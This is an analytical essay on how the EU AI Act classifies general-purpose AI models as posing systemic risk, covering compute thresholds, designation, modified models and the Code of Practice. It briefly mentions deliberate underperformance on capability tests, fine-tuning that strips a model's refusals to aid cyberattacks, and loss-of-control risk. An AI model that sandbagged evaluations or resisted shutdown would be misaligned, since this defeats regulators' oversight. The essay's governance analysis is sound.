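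Financial regulators therefore study the connections between institutions. Article 3(65) instead ties systemic risk to the capabilities of individual models. Suppose 40 banks use trading programs built on similar mid-range models, and all 40 sell the same assets in the same minute. A financial regulator would recognise this as systemic risk. Under the AI Act it probably does not count, because none of the models is among the most advanced and the danger comes from their acting together. For this reason, Hacker and colleagues think the Act's definition contradicts decades of research.

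The Act does use the term "systemic risk" in an unusual way, but the financial definition would not have suited the Act's most serious cases. A pathogen made with a chatbot's help could kill many people without setting off a chain of company failures. Some earlier scholars, whom Hacker and colleagues cite, see the label as a precaution under uncertainty that doesn't depend on a threat to any particular system's stability. That is probably the best way to understand it. In the AI Act, the term means roughly large-scale danger from the most capable models.

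The EU's Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, uses the term differently again. It has no general definition of systemic risk. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce risks in four listed areas:

- illegal content
- fundamental rights, including non-discrimination
- public debate, elections and public security
- gender-based violence, public health, the protection of minors, and physical and mental well-being

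Critics object that such an open-ended list leaves room for political pressure and for bargaining by the platforms. But the older law separates two things that Article 3(65) combines. The number of users determines which platforms have duties, and the list determines what they must look for. A platform with 50 million users has to consider discrimination even if smaller platforms discriminate just as much. Hacker and colleagues think the older law's approach is better, mainly because of this separation.

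The AI Act and the Digital Services Act overlap when a platform builds in a general-purpose model, as X did with Grok. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, regulators should presume that a platform which manages its risks under the Digital Services Act has also met the corresponding duties for the model, unless significant risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover. Hacker and colleagues accept this presumption only if the platform's assessment includes how the model and the platform increase each other's risks. For example, a false or abusive image does more damage once a recommendation algorithm has shown it to millions of people.

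### Four test cases

Helping someone make a biological weapon easily fits the Act's definition of systemic risk if the newest models help an attacker much more than older ones do. The threat to public health is foreseeable, and every product built on such a model may provide the same help.

Specialised biology models are harder to classify. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a model that generates proteins, meets many of the criteria for systemic risk. But the class includes only general-purpose models, and the Act is ambiguous about whether biological models qualify. The Commission's guidelines use the ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video, as a rule of thumb for identifying general-purpose models. They allow exceptions for other models that are general, but exclude a model that can only simulate weather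 or physical systems. A biology model could therefore help an attacker more than any chatbot and still fall outside the class because its abilities are too narrow.

**Discrimination by a widely used older model.** Suppose thousands of employers still rank applicants with a language model from 2023 that is biased against older people. If the newest models are just as biased, the risk is not specific to them, so it is not systemic under the reading by degree.

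The research is mixed on whether bias gets worse as models advance. In the studies that Hacker and colleagues review, training larger models on human or AI feedback reduced some explicit biases, but implicit bias seemed to increase with size in the Llama and GPT families. They nevertheless conclude that discrimination at scale counts as a systemic risk of the most advanced models, partly because people use those models more widely and trust them more. This argument is weaker than the rest of their paper because it depends more on reach than on capability, and a popular old model can easily have more users than a new one.

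The old model's reach may also bring it into the class. Under the European Commission's edition of *Article 51*, the Commission can designate a model that has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of the most advanced models. The legislators' explanation, in the European Commission's edition of *Recital 111*, attributes systemic risks to "particularly high capabilities" but also accepts that a model may present them because of its reach in the internal market. In its questions and answers, the Commission says that less advanced models can pose systemic risks through reach. It could probably designate the old model on that basis, though the provider could reasonably argue otherwise in court, relying on the word "specific". The applicants' protection does not depend entirely on the outcome, because a tool that ranks them is high-risk whatever model it uses.

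**Sexualised deepfakes from a modest image model.** A text-to-image model can count as general-purpose under the Commission's guidelines if its training took more than 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the amount at which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities. Such a model can produce fake nude pictures of real people, which Hacker and colleagues cite as a documented case of severe harm from models behind the frontier. The harm is serious and spreads easily, but it does not meet the Act's definition of systemic risk, because a better model adds little to the danger once a modest one can make a convincing picture.

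Legislators dealt with this by banning AI systems that make such images, and did not change the systemic-risk rules. The published Digital Omnibus changed other definitions in Article 3 but not those of systemic risk and high-impact capabilities. This was reasonable, because a ban on a specific abuse reaches a small app that has no frontier model behind it, and does not require the app's maker to study weapons or loss of control. The ban applies to AI systems, so it is less clear whether it covers a developer who publishes only a model, with no interface.

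The scholars and the Commission disagree about whether a top model with near-perfect safeguards belongs in the systemic-risk class. Hacker and colleagues argue that high-impact capabilities are necessary for systemic risk but not sufficient, so a very capable model should stay out of the class if its safeguards mean it could not cause large-scale harm. They can point to Article 52(2), which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces beside *Art. 51 AI Act*. It lets a provider argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.

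In its guidelines, the European Commission rejects safeguards, existing or planned, as a reason for excluding a model from the systemic-risk class. It considers that the model still poses systemic risks, and that the safeguards count towards the provider's duty to reduce them. Only the Court of Justice can settle the point, but the Commission's position seems stronger because safeguards need upkeep and users may find ways around them. If good safeguards removed a model from the class, the provider would also lose its legal duty to keep testing them, and they might then get worse.

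A model that never learned anything dangerous may have a better chance of avoiding the systemic-risk class than one that learned how to make a pathogen but refuses to explain it. When providers dispute that their models have high-impact capabilities, the Commission asks how they selected and processed the training data. Leaving out virology could be evidence of lower capability, but a model that was otherwise among the best in the world would probably stay in the class.

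### Is the definition too narrow?

Hacker and colleagues want to remove the condition about the Union market. If it covers only economic effects, it is a strange test for harm to dignity or democracy. The Digital Services Act has no such condition, even though both laws rest on the same treaty article about the internal market. Until then, they propose reading the condition more broadly, treating fundamental rights as part of the legal order that makes up the market. Their objection is fair but will rarely decide a case, because very large harms nearly always have economic effects too. Hacker and colleagues point out that biased hiring keeps workers out of the jobs that suit them best, and that biased credit scoring cuts people off from capital.

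They also object that the standard changes over time. A model may leave the class because competitors have overtaken it, even though it is as dangerous and as widely used as before. If progress stalls and many models are about equally good, it becomes unclear which are the "most advanced".

This is a real flaw in the wording, but the procedure makes it less serious. A provider that disputes its model's classification must present its arguments when it notifies the Commission, and under the guidelines the model is compared with others at that time. Articles 51 and 52 don't automatically release a model from the class when a better one appears. Older models could still leave the class together if the Commission raised the computation threshold to keep up with the frontier. That would be reasonable if society had adapted to what the models can do, for instance by fixing the security flaws they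 could find, because they would then be less dangerous than before. It would be a mistake if they could still help someone make a weapon.

The most important objection is to the link with the most advanced models, because it tends to exclude harms that shrink as models improve, however large they remain. One example is hallucination, where models present false information as fact. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2024 study with hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for its successor, GPT-4. Since better models hallucinate less, it is hard to call the risk specific to them, even if errors in more widely trusted models mislead more people. Hacker and colleagues think climate damage does qualify, because the most advanced models use disproportionate amounts of energy.

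The usual reply is that the definition must be narrow to keep the burden on a few companies. In its questions and answers, the European Commission estimated that only "a handful of companies" developed systemic-risk models at the time, and it justified singling out the most advanced models on the grounds that they may pose novel risks. Nobody has much experience with a model that can do things no earlier model could, so it makes sense to require its developer to look for dangers before others find them. If every model capable of widespread bias were in the class, many small providers would need the same evaluations and security as the largest laboratories, and most would find nothing new.

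Hacker and colleagues accept that legislators may limit the duties in this way. They would define systemic risk broadly and specify separately which providers have duties, based on training computation, benchmark scores, release dates or company size. The duties could still fall on the same few companies, but the law would no longer imply that less capable models cannot cause widespread harm.

This would affect providers' duties, because Article 55 requires them to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The definition therefore determines which dangers they must examine as well as which models are in the class. The need to spare small firms is a good reason to limit how many companies have duties, but not to let the largest ones overlook a serious harm because older models cause it too. A better reason would be that action by those companies alone achieves little, since people can switch to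 an older model. That is convincing for deepfakes, because an abuser will look for a model that produces them. It is much less convincing for hallucinations, because the people they mislead are not trying to get false answers, and most would not switch to a less accurate model if the best ones improved.

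## How a model comes to be classified as posing systemic risk

Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act set out the procedure for classifying a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk. A model can enter the class in two ways. Under Article 51(1)(a), it qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. This requires no decision. In its guidelines, the European Commission takes the view that a model enters the class as soon as it has these capabilities, and that its provider has the extra duties from then on. Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can also classify a model by a decision, known as designation.

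### The capability test and the presumption

Providers cannot easily apply the capability test themselves because Article 51 calls for "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks" but does not name any. The European Commission can specify them through delegated acts, which are secondary laws that it adopts and that the Parliament or the Council can block. It does not seem to have adopted such an act by early December 2026.

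In practice, classification depends on the presumption in Article 51(2) that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations that a computer performs on numbers.

The capability test and the compute presumption can lead to different results. Suppose a company finds a more efficient training method and matches the world's best models with only 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Its model passes the capability test, so it is in the class. But under the guidelines, a provider currently has to notify the Commission only if its model crosses the compute threshold or if it heavily modifies a model that already has high-impact capabilities. The company would have all the duties of the class without having to report that the model exists, and because there are no official benchmarks, it could plausibly claim not to have known that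 the model was in the class.

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, recruited outside experts to work on such problems. Their six studies cover compute, benchmarks, generality, modified models and reach, and the European Commission (2025) presented them as groundwork for applying the Act. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose a single capability score. The regulator would choose a varied set of tests, such as difficult science questions and programming exercises, and combine the results. Principal components analysis, a statistical method, would set the weight of each test by finding the combination of scores that best accounts for the differences between models. A model would have high-impact capabilities if it scored above a threshold based on a reference model.

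Hobbhahn and colleagues would update the method every six months and take precautions against companies that deliberately do badly on the tests. The updates are essential because a test stops distinguishing between models once most of them get nearly everything right. They leave the choice of reference model to the regulator because statistical methods cannot determine it.

### Counting the operations

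For a typical large language model, the guidelines accept a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), another of the Joint Research Centre studies, explains that the 6 comes from the two stages of each training step. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

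Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, just under two-thirds of the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by the same formula, nearly four times the threshold. Erben and colleagues compare this estimate with a more detailed calculation, which gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

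Applying the formula takes more care with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters, which can change the result. The third model in the table is invented.

| Model | Parameters counted | Training tokens | Training compute | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, all active | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
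| Llama 3.1 405B, all active | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 600 billion parameters, 40 billion active | 40 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^24 | No |

If all 600 billion parameters counted, the last model would come to 5.4 × 10^25 and be well inside the class.

Providers can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. With the figures the guidelines use for Nvidia's H100 chip (a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation), 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days.

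The compute count includes fine-tuning as well as the main training run. It also includes generating training data with another model, unless the data is public. If a company generates 100 examples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Safety testing and failed experiments do not count. In distillation, a company transfers the abilities of a larger "parent" model to a smaller one, and the compute used to train the parent does not count toward the smaller model's total. A small model can therefore have much of a large model's skill with only a fraction of its official compute.

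Companies are allowed an error of up to 30% when they estimate training compute. A company could therefore properly report 8 × 10^24 floating-point operations for a model that used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold for presuming systemic risk.

### Notice and rebuttal

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model crosses the threshold, or after learning that it will. Providers usually learn this before the model crosses, because they reserve chips and money long before training starts. Erben and colleagues think that developers are typically sure enough of it one to three weeks before the final run begins.

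Suppose a company plans to train a model with 300 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens. The formula gives 2.2 × 10^25, so the company has to notify the Commission before the model exists, state the figure and explain its method. If the figure were 9 × 10^24, the company would not have to notify yet, but it would have to keep counting compute. The Commission treats any later training by the same provider as part of the same model's life, so another 2 × 10^24 would take the model over the threshold.

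The Commission learns from such an early notice that a powerful model is coming, but learns little about what the model will be able to do. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend two more reports, one after training and one when the model is final.

The company can use its notice to argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It might use smaller versions of the model to forecast its benchmark scores and show that those scores fall well short of the best models' scores. The burden of proof is on the company, and its evidence must manifestly call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so the company should find it easier to argue this for a model at 1.1 × 10^25 than for one at 10^26.

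The duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments. Before the Commission rejects them, the company can see a draft of the decision, comment on it and consult its file. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when the company is told of the decision. But the company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, for instance because further training has made the model much better.

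The procedure is demanding for a company that must argue about a model it has not yet trained. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that systemic risk works in the Act less as a concrete threshold than as a proxy for uncertainty about general-purpose models. The rebuttal rules fit that description well, because while nobody knows what a model will be able to do, the provider must treat it as risky until the Commission agrees otherwise. That seems reasonable for a model far above the threshold, but harder to justify for one just over it whose developer is clearly behind the frontier.

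### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
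- the training compute, which the Commission may also infer from cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks, including how many tasks the model can do, how readily it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and what tools it can use
- reach in the internal market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
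- the number of registered end users

Annex XIII does not weight its criteria or set an overall threshold. A model with 12,000 business users has high reach under the annex, but the Commission would still have to decide whether its impact is equivalent to that of a frontier model. One of the Joint Research Centre studies proposes making more use of reach. According to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, the study acknowledges that more providers might have to comply and that regulators would need expertise in monitoring effects on society, such as bias and misinformation. Reach is a sensible criterion for harms that grow with the number of users, but a poor guide to the danger of a model that could help a single attacker.

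The Commission can also designate a model because its provider failed to send a required notice. In that case the duties apply from the day the model first met the capability condition, not from when the provider learns of the decision, as they do after an ordinary designation. The provider may therefore already have been in breach for months, and the Commission can fine it.

Once six months have passed since an ordinary designation, the provider can ask for a reassessment. The request must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

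Article 52(6), which Hannes Snellman reproduces, requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. No such list seems to be public yet, so a firm that builds on someone else's model cannot look up whether that model is classified as posing systemic risk.

### When another firm modifies the model

Many firms take an existing model and train it further. If each of them became the provider of a new model, a hospital that fine-tuned a frontier model on its own reports might have to assess the risk of large-scale cyberattacks. The guidelines avoid this with the rule of thumb that a firm becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

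For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. By the same formula, reaching that takes training the whole model on 5.2 trillion more tokens, or a third of the original data. A firm that neither knows nor can estimate the original compute instead uses a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. The Commission's usual minimum for a general-purpose model is 10^23 FLOP.

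| Original model | Limit if the firm knows the original compute | Limit if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 405 billion parameters, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^25 (5.2 trillion tokens) | 3.3 × 10^24 (1.4 trillion tokens) |
| 70 billion parameters, 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.1 × 10^24 (5 trillion tokens) | 3.3 × 10^22 (79 billion tokens) |

For the smaller model, the limit is more than 60 times stricter if the firm modifying it doesn't know how much compute went into the original. This gives firms that modify models a good reason to ask for that figure.

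A firm that modifies an ordinary model beyond the limit has to document only its own changes and the data it added, but a firm that does the same to a systemic-risk model becomes the provider of a new systemic-risk model and must notify the Commission. Modification can also turn an ordinary model into a systemic-risk model, because the guidelines appear to count the compute used to train the original. Adding 4 × 10^24 FLOP to the 70-billion-parameter model, for example, would bring the total to 1.03 × 10^25.

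The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach a third of the original compute and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking". But a modification can greatly change the risk with little compute. For example, a firm might remove a model's refusals to help with cyberattacks using far less than 1% of the original compute. Since the rule is only indicative, the Commission could still treat that firm as a provider if the modification significantly changed the systemic risk. The Commission also reasons in its guidelines that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effects of very large modifications, which suggests that it should foresee the effects of small ones. According to the European Commission's list of the studies, another Joint Research Centre study would use changes in a modified model's behaviour to decide whether it is new. That would suit the cyberattack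 example much better, though it would require testing each modified model.

### Compute as a stand-in for danger

The case for counting operations is practical, since the operations are not dangerous in themselves. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is currently the most suitable way to identify models that deserve further scrutiny, because it correlates with capabilities and risks, developers can measure it before there is anything to test, and outsiders can verify it. Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, add that large amounts of compute are expensive, so a threshold concentrates the duties on the companies with the most resources. This advantage concerns what firms can afford and has little to do with how dangerous their models are.

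Training compute correlates strongly with general ability. Erben and colleagues reproduce data on 231 language models, in which those trained with more compute are clearly better at predicting text. Compute also predicts average performance over many tasks, though less reliably. It does not predict performance on individual tasks well, which is a serious weakness here because danger often depends on one particular skill. For example, a regulator worried about cyberattacks wants to know whether a model can find security flaws, and can learn only part of that from its average score.

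Verifying a provider's compute estimate is also harder in practice than in principle. A regulator can compare the estimate from the formula with one based on the provider's hardware. These usually agree to within a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence that something is wrong. Cloud companies could confirm the figures from their own records, but around three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and it is unclear whether the Act lets the Commission demand those records.

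The threshold misses some models it should catch. With better algorithms and data, developers can reach the same abilities with less compute. Companies also improve their models through later training aimed at particular skills and by letting them work longer on each answer. The compute spent on answering users does not count as training. Erben and colleagues cite DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model whose developer spent about 20% of its compute after the main training run, as a sign that compute is shifting toward later training. They write that compute thresholds would no longer work as a preventive tool if companies mostly improved existing models cheaply instead of training larger ones.

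The threshold also covers models that pose little extra danger. A company might use 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model on poor data and end up with a mediocre chatbot.

These errors matter less if the Commission only uses compute to decide which models to look at first. The provider of the mediocre chatbot can rebut the presumption and has good reason to. It is harder to correct the error when a model that poses systemic risk falls below the threshold, because its provider usually sends no notice and the Commission has to discover the model, gather evidence and defend a designation. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Compute is probably still the best single measure available before training, but the Act relies heavily on designation to catch the models that compute misses, and designation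 is the part of the procedure that demands the most from the Commission.

### ESM3, a hard case for designation

ESM3, the protein model from the previous section, shows how difficult designation can be. It works with a protein's sequence, structure and function. A user supplies part of this information and the model fills in the rest, which makes it useful for designing new proteins.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* divides a biological attack into seven steps and judges that ESM3 could make four of them easier. These judgments are subjective, as the paper acknowledges, and no experiment supports them. Other researchers it cites doubt that today's biological tools add much to the real danger. Still, designation does not require proof that someone has used a model to cause harm, and the potential harm here is very large.

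The Commission would first have to accept that ESM3 is a general-purpose model, despite its own guidelines. Recital 98 of the Act supports this, because it treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale, and even the smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. The Commission would then have to find that ESM3's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. For this step, the paper relies on ESM3's leading position in protein design and on Annex XIII, which names biological sequences as a type of input and output.

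The reference to biological sequences is the best legal argument for designation, but it is not decisive, because the reference could be to a large language model that also handles genetic data. A court might also doubt that a model that cannot hold a conversation or write a program has capabilities "equivalent" to those of a model that can do both.

The numbers are also inconsistent. The paper gives a training compute of 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest version, which anyone can download, but the formula gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 for its 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens. The higher figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters and is available only through a service with safety filters. If so, the largest version is about a tenth of the way to the systemic-risk threshold. The smallest version is below even the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission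 uses to identify general-purpose models, and would still be below it if its developers had gone through the data ten times.

This makes a designation less useful and less secure. The large version is presumably better at difficult tasks, but its developer already controls access to it. Access to the small version is not controlled, and a later decision cannot recall copies already downloaded. The paper also suggests revising the guidelines, amending the Act so that the Commission can designate specialised models directly, and using other laws such as export controls. An amendment would be slow, but it seems the best of these options because the Commission could then assess how dangerous a biology model is without first establishing how general it is.

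### The dispute over the threshold

Legislators chose the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations in 2023, probably to capture the most advanced models of that time. Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. Three more years at that pace would multiply it by 64 to 125. A threshold set at the level of the most advanced models would then be around a hundredth of the compute used to train their successors.

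Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many models now exceed 10^25. Many developers do not publish their training compute, so Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates it for some language models from their benchmark scores. This gives a rough count, but it infers compute from capability, the reverse of what the Act does. Forecasts have varied widely. Erben and colleagues gave ranges for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and across these the lowest figure was 25 models and the highest was 2,007. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. Far fewer models would exceed a threshold of 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 notable models above that level by 2026 and more than 200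 by 2030.

In January 2025, a French government paper obtained by Bertuzzi and Comte (2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*) called for the threshold, criteria and indicators to be updated before the duties began that August. Germany joined the campaign. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the two governments wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. This argument is about the firms' capacity to comply, and being local does not make a firm's models safer.

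Outside experts reached a similar conclusion for other reasons. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who often warns of catastrophic risks, was among those who supported revising the threshold and giving providers a way to rebut the presumption. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26, because the present figure covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They would aim to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, few enough for regulators to examine properly.

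The regulator's limited capacity is a weaker argument for keeping the class small than it seems. A unit of 36 people could not study each of 60 models in depth, but the AI Office could concentrate on the most worrying ones while the other providers still carried out their own risk assessments. A more serious objection to a large class is that those assessments might find only what the leading companies had already found.

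There is also an argument for lowering the threshold, because a given amount of compute produces a more capable model as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency doubled every year, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2026 would be about as capable as one trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023. The threshold would then cover models that are far behind the frontier but more capable than any legislators had seen when they chose it. Regulators should raise the threshold as the frontier advances if they want to study new dangers as they appear, and lower it if they want to keep a dangerous ability under control.

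The Act mostly supports raising the threshold, since the Act's standard moves with the frontier. Erben and colleagues consider setting the threshold automatically at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If that run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 and Llama 3.1 405B would fall below it. This rule would be simple, but it would ignore efficiency gains, and companies could not be sure of the threshold in advance. Erben and colleagues prefer continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, and also suggest formal reviews twice a year.

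The Commission has so far not changed the threshold. It planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025 and wanted to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of digital law. When it proposed the Digital Omnibus that November, the industry association CCIA complained of a missed chance to raise an "outdated" threshold (quoted in Euronews, 2025). Bertuzzi found that the Commission had still not committed to a change by April 2026. The consolidated Act of 27 July 2026 keeps the threshold at 10^25, and no later delegated act seems to have altered it.

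Article 51(3) says the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts to update the thresholds, but only "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art, and it sets no deadline. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes updating the threshold as a statutory duty, but a court would be unlikely to force a particular number on the Commission, because EU judges allow it discretion on technical questions.

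Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would be reasonable, but only if the Commission also adopted benchmarks for the capability test. Otherwise, a company whose model matched the most advanced ones with 8 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute would no longer have to notify the Commission, which would have to find the model on its own.

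## What providers of systemic-risk models must do

*Article 53* of the EU AI Act gives every provider of a general-purpose model four main duties. *Article 55* adds four more if the model poses systemic risk.

| Duty | Who has it | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | All providers | Record how the company trained and tested the model, and show this to the AI Office on request |
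| Information for firms that build on the model | All providers | Explain what the model can and cannot do |
| Copyright policy | All providers | Respect publishers who have reserved their rights against data mining |
| Public summary of training content | All providers | Fill in the AI Office's template and publish it |
| Model evaluation | Systemic-risk models only | Test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave |
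| Risk assessment and mitigation | Systemic-risk models only | Find the systemic risks from developing, selling and using the model, and reduce them |
| Incident reports | Systemic-risk models only | Tell the AI Office about serious incidents without undue delay |
| Cybersecurity | Systemic-risk models only | Protect the model and the hardware it runs on |

The Article 53 duties mostly concern records. None of them requires a provider to reduce a risk, so a provider could meet them all and still release a dangerous model. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose systemic risk.

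Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its use, so the work starts before release. *Recital 114*, in the European Commission's edition, says providers should evaluate a model, especially before it first reaches the market, and keep managing its risks afterwards. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### The legal standing of the Code

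Article 55 is less than a page long and does not explain how much testing is enough or when a risk is acceptable. Most large providers rely on the Code of Practice for that guidance. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last concerns Article 55. That chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, turns the article's four duties into ten commitments, with detailed measures under each.

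Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance, and providers may rely on it until a harmonised European standard replaces it. According to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, only companies that follow harmonised standards enjoy a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume they comply with the Act. The chapter also states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Code therefore gives weaker legal protection than CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested when it wrote that signatories enjoy the presumption.

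Signatories still benefit, because the Commission focuses on whether they keep to the Code and may count this in their favour when it sets a fine. They can withdraw at any time. The AI Office plans to review the Code at least every two years, and any new version would apply only to those that sign it.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 companies that have signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), it called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". Meta declined to sign (Bertuzzi, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, 2025). Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the Commission's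 list.

Companies that have not signed the Code have the same duties under the Act but must show in another way that they meet them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing the Code, they have to report their measures to the AI Office and explain why these are sufficient, for instance by comparing them with the Code in a gap analysis. They may also get more requests for information and model access. The Code is therefore likely to be the standard even for Meta. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models.

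### The framework and its forecasts

The example of an invented company, Halden, shows how the chapter works. Halden has signed the Code and already sells one systemic-risk model. It plans to train a second, Halden 2, with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the threshold. It notifies the Commission on 1 February 2027 and hopes to release the model in September.

Halden first needs a Safety and Security Framework, a document that explains how it manages systemic risk across its models. The company must approve the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, so by 1 March, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. It must include:

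- the points during and after training at which Halden will run quick tests
- the risk tiers it uses, and why they keep the risk acceptable
- the safeguards that each tier requires
- forecasts of when its models will pass into a higher tier
- whether outsiders, such as governments, have a say in decisions to release a model
- who is responsible for each part of the work

The chapter separates the people who create risks from those who check them. Halden's head of research can be in charge of managing the risks of new models, but a different executive, who isn't responsible for delivering research or products, should monitor that work. A board committee oversees both, and an internal auditor reports to the board on whether the system works. Companies may assign these roles differently if that suits the risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of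 Practice* (2026) gives providers a checklist for these roles, interprets them in light of proportionality, and notes that they reflect good practice in other safety-critical industries.

For every risk that has tiers, Halden must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and can draw on surveys or on forecasts made jointly with other companies. Halden's current model is in the first tier for hacking ability, so the company might estimate a 25% chance of exceeding that tier by the end of 2027 and a 70% chance by the end of 2028. It must also explain its assumptions, such as how fast its computing budget will grow.

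Such a forecast is useful because safeguards take time to build. A company that expects to need much stronger security in 18 months can start hiring now, and the AI Office gets some warning as well. The chapter sets no standard of accuracy, but if Halden gave a 5% chance of passing the tier in the next year and then passed it in three months, the AI Office would have good reason to doubt its other estimates.

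Quick tests begin during training. They can be automatic and need not meet the standards for a full evaluation. Halden chooses to run them after each quarter of its planned compute. At the halfway point, Halden 2 solves 20 of 60 simple hacking exercises, and at three-quarters it solves 48. The chapter requires Halden to broaden or deepen its assessment if such results call for it, so after this jump it should bring in its security specialists before training finishes. Whatever the quick tests show, Halden must complete a full assessment before release.

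### Finding and measuring the risks

The full assessment begins with a list of risks. Signatories must always include four, which the chapter calls specified systemic risks:

- **chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons**: the model makes attacks or accidents much easier to cause, or much worse
- **loss of control**: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
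- **cyber offence**: the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for example by finding security flaws automatically
- **harmful manipulation**: the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers

Halden cannot leave out any of these risks, even one it believes Halden 2 does not pose. It must also search for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. For each risk on its final list, it writes scenarios. One might describe a criminal gang that uses Halden 2 to break into the networks of 30 hospitals and demand a ransom.

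Halden then analyses each risk. It collects information that does not depend on the model, such as records of past attacks on hospitals, and tests what Halden 2 can do. Suitable methods include question sets, simulated tasks, attacks by hired experts, and "uplift" studies that compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model. Under the chapter, the provider can largely choose which methods to use, but they must be at least state of the art.

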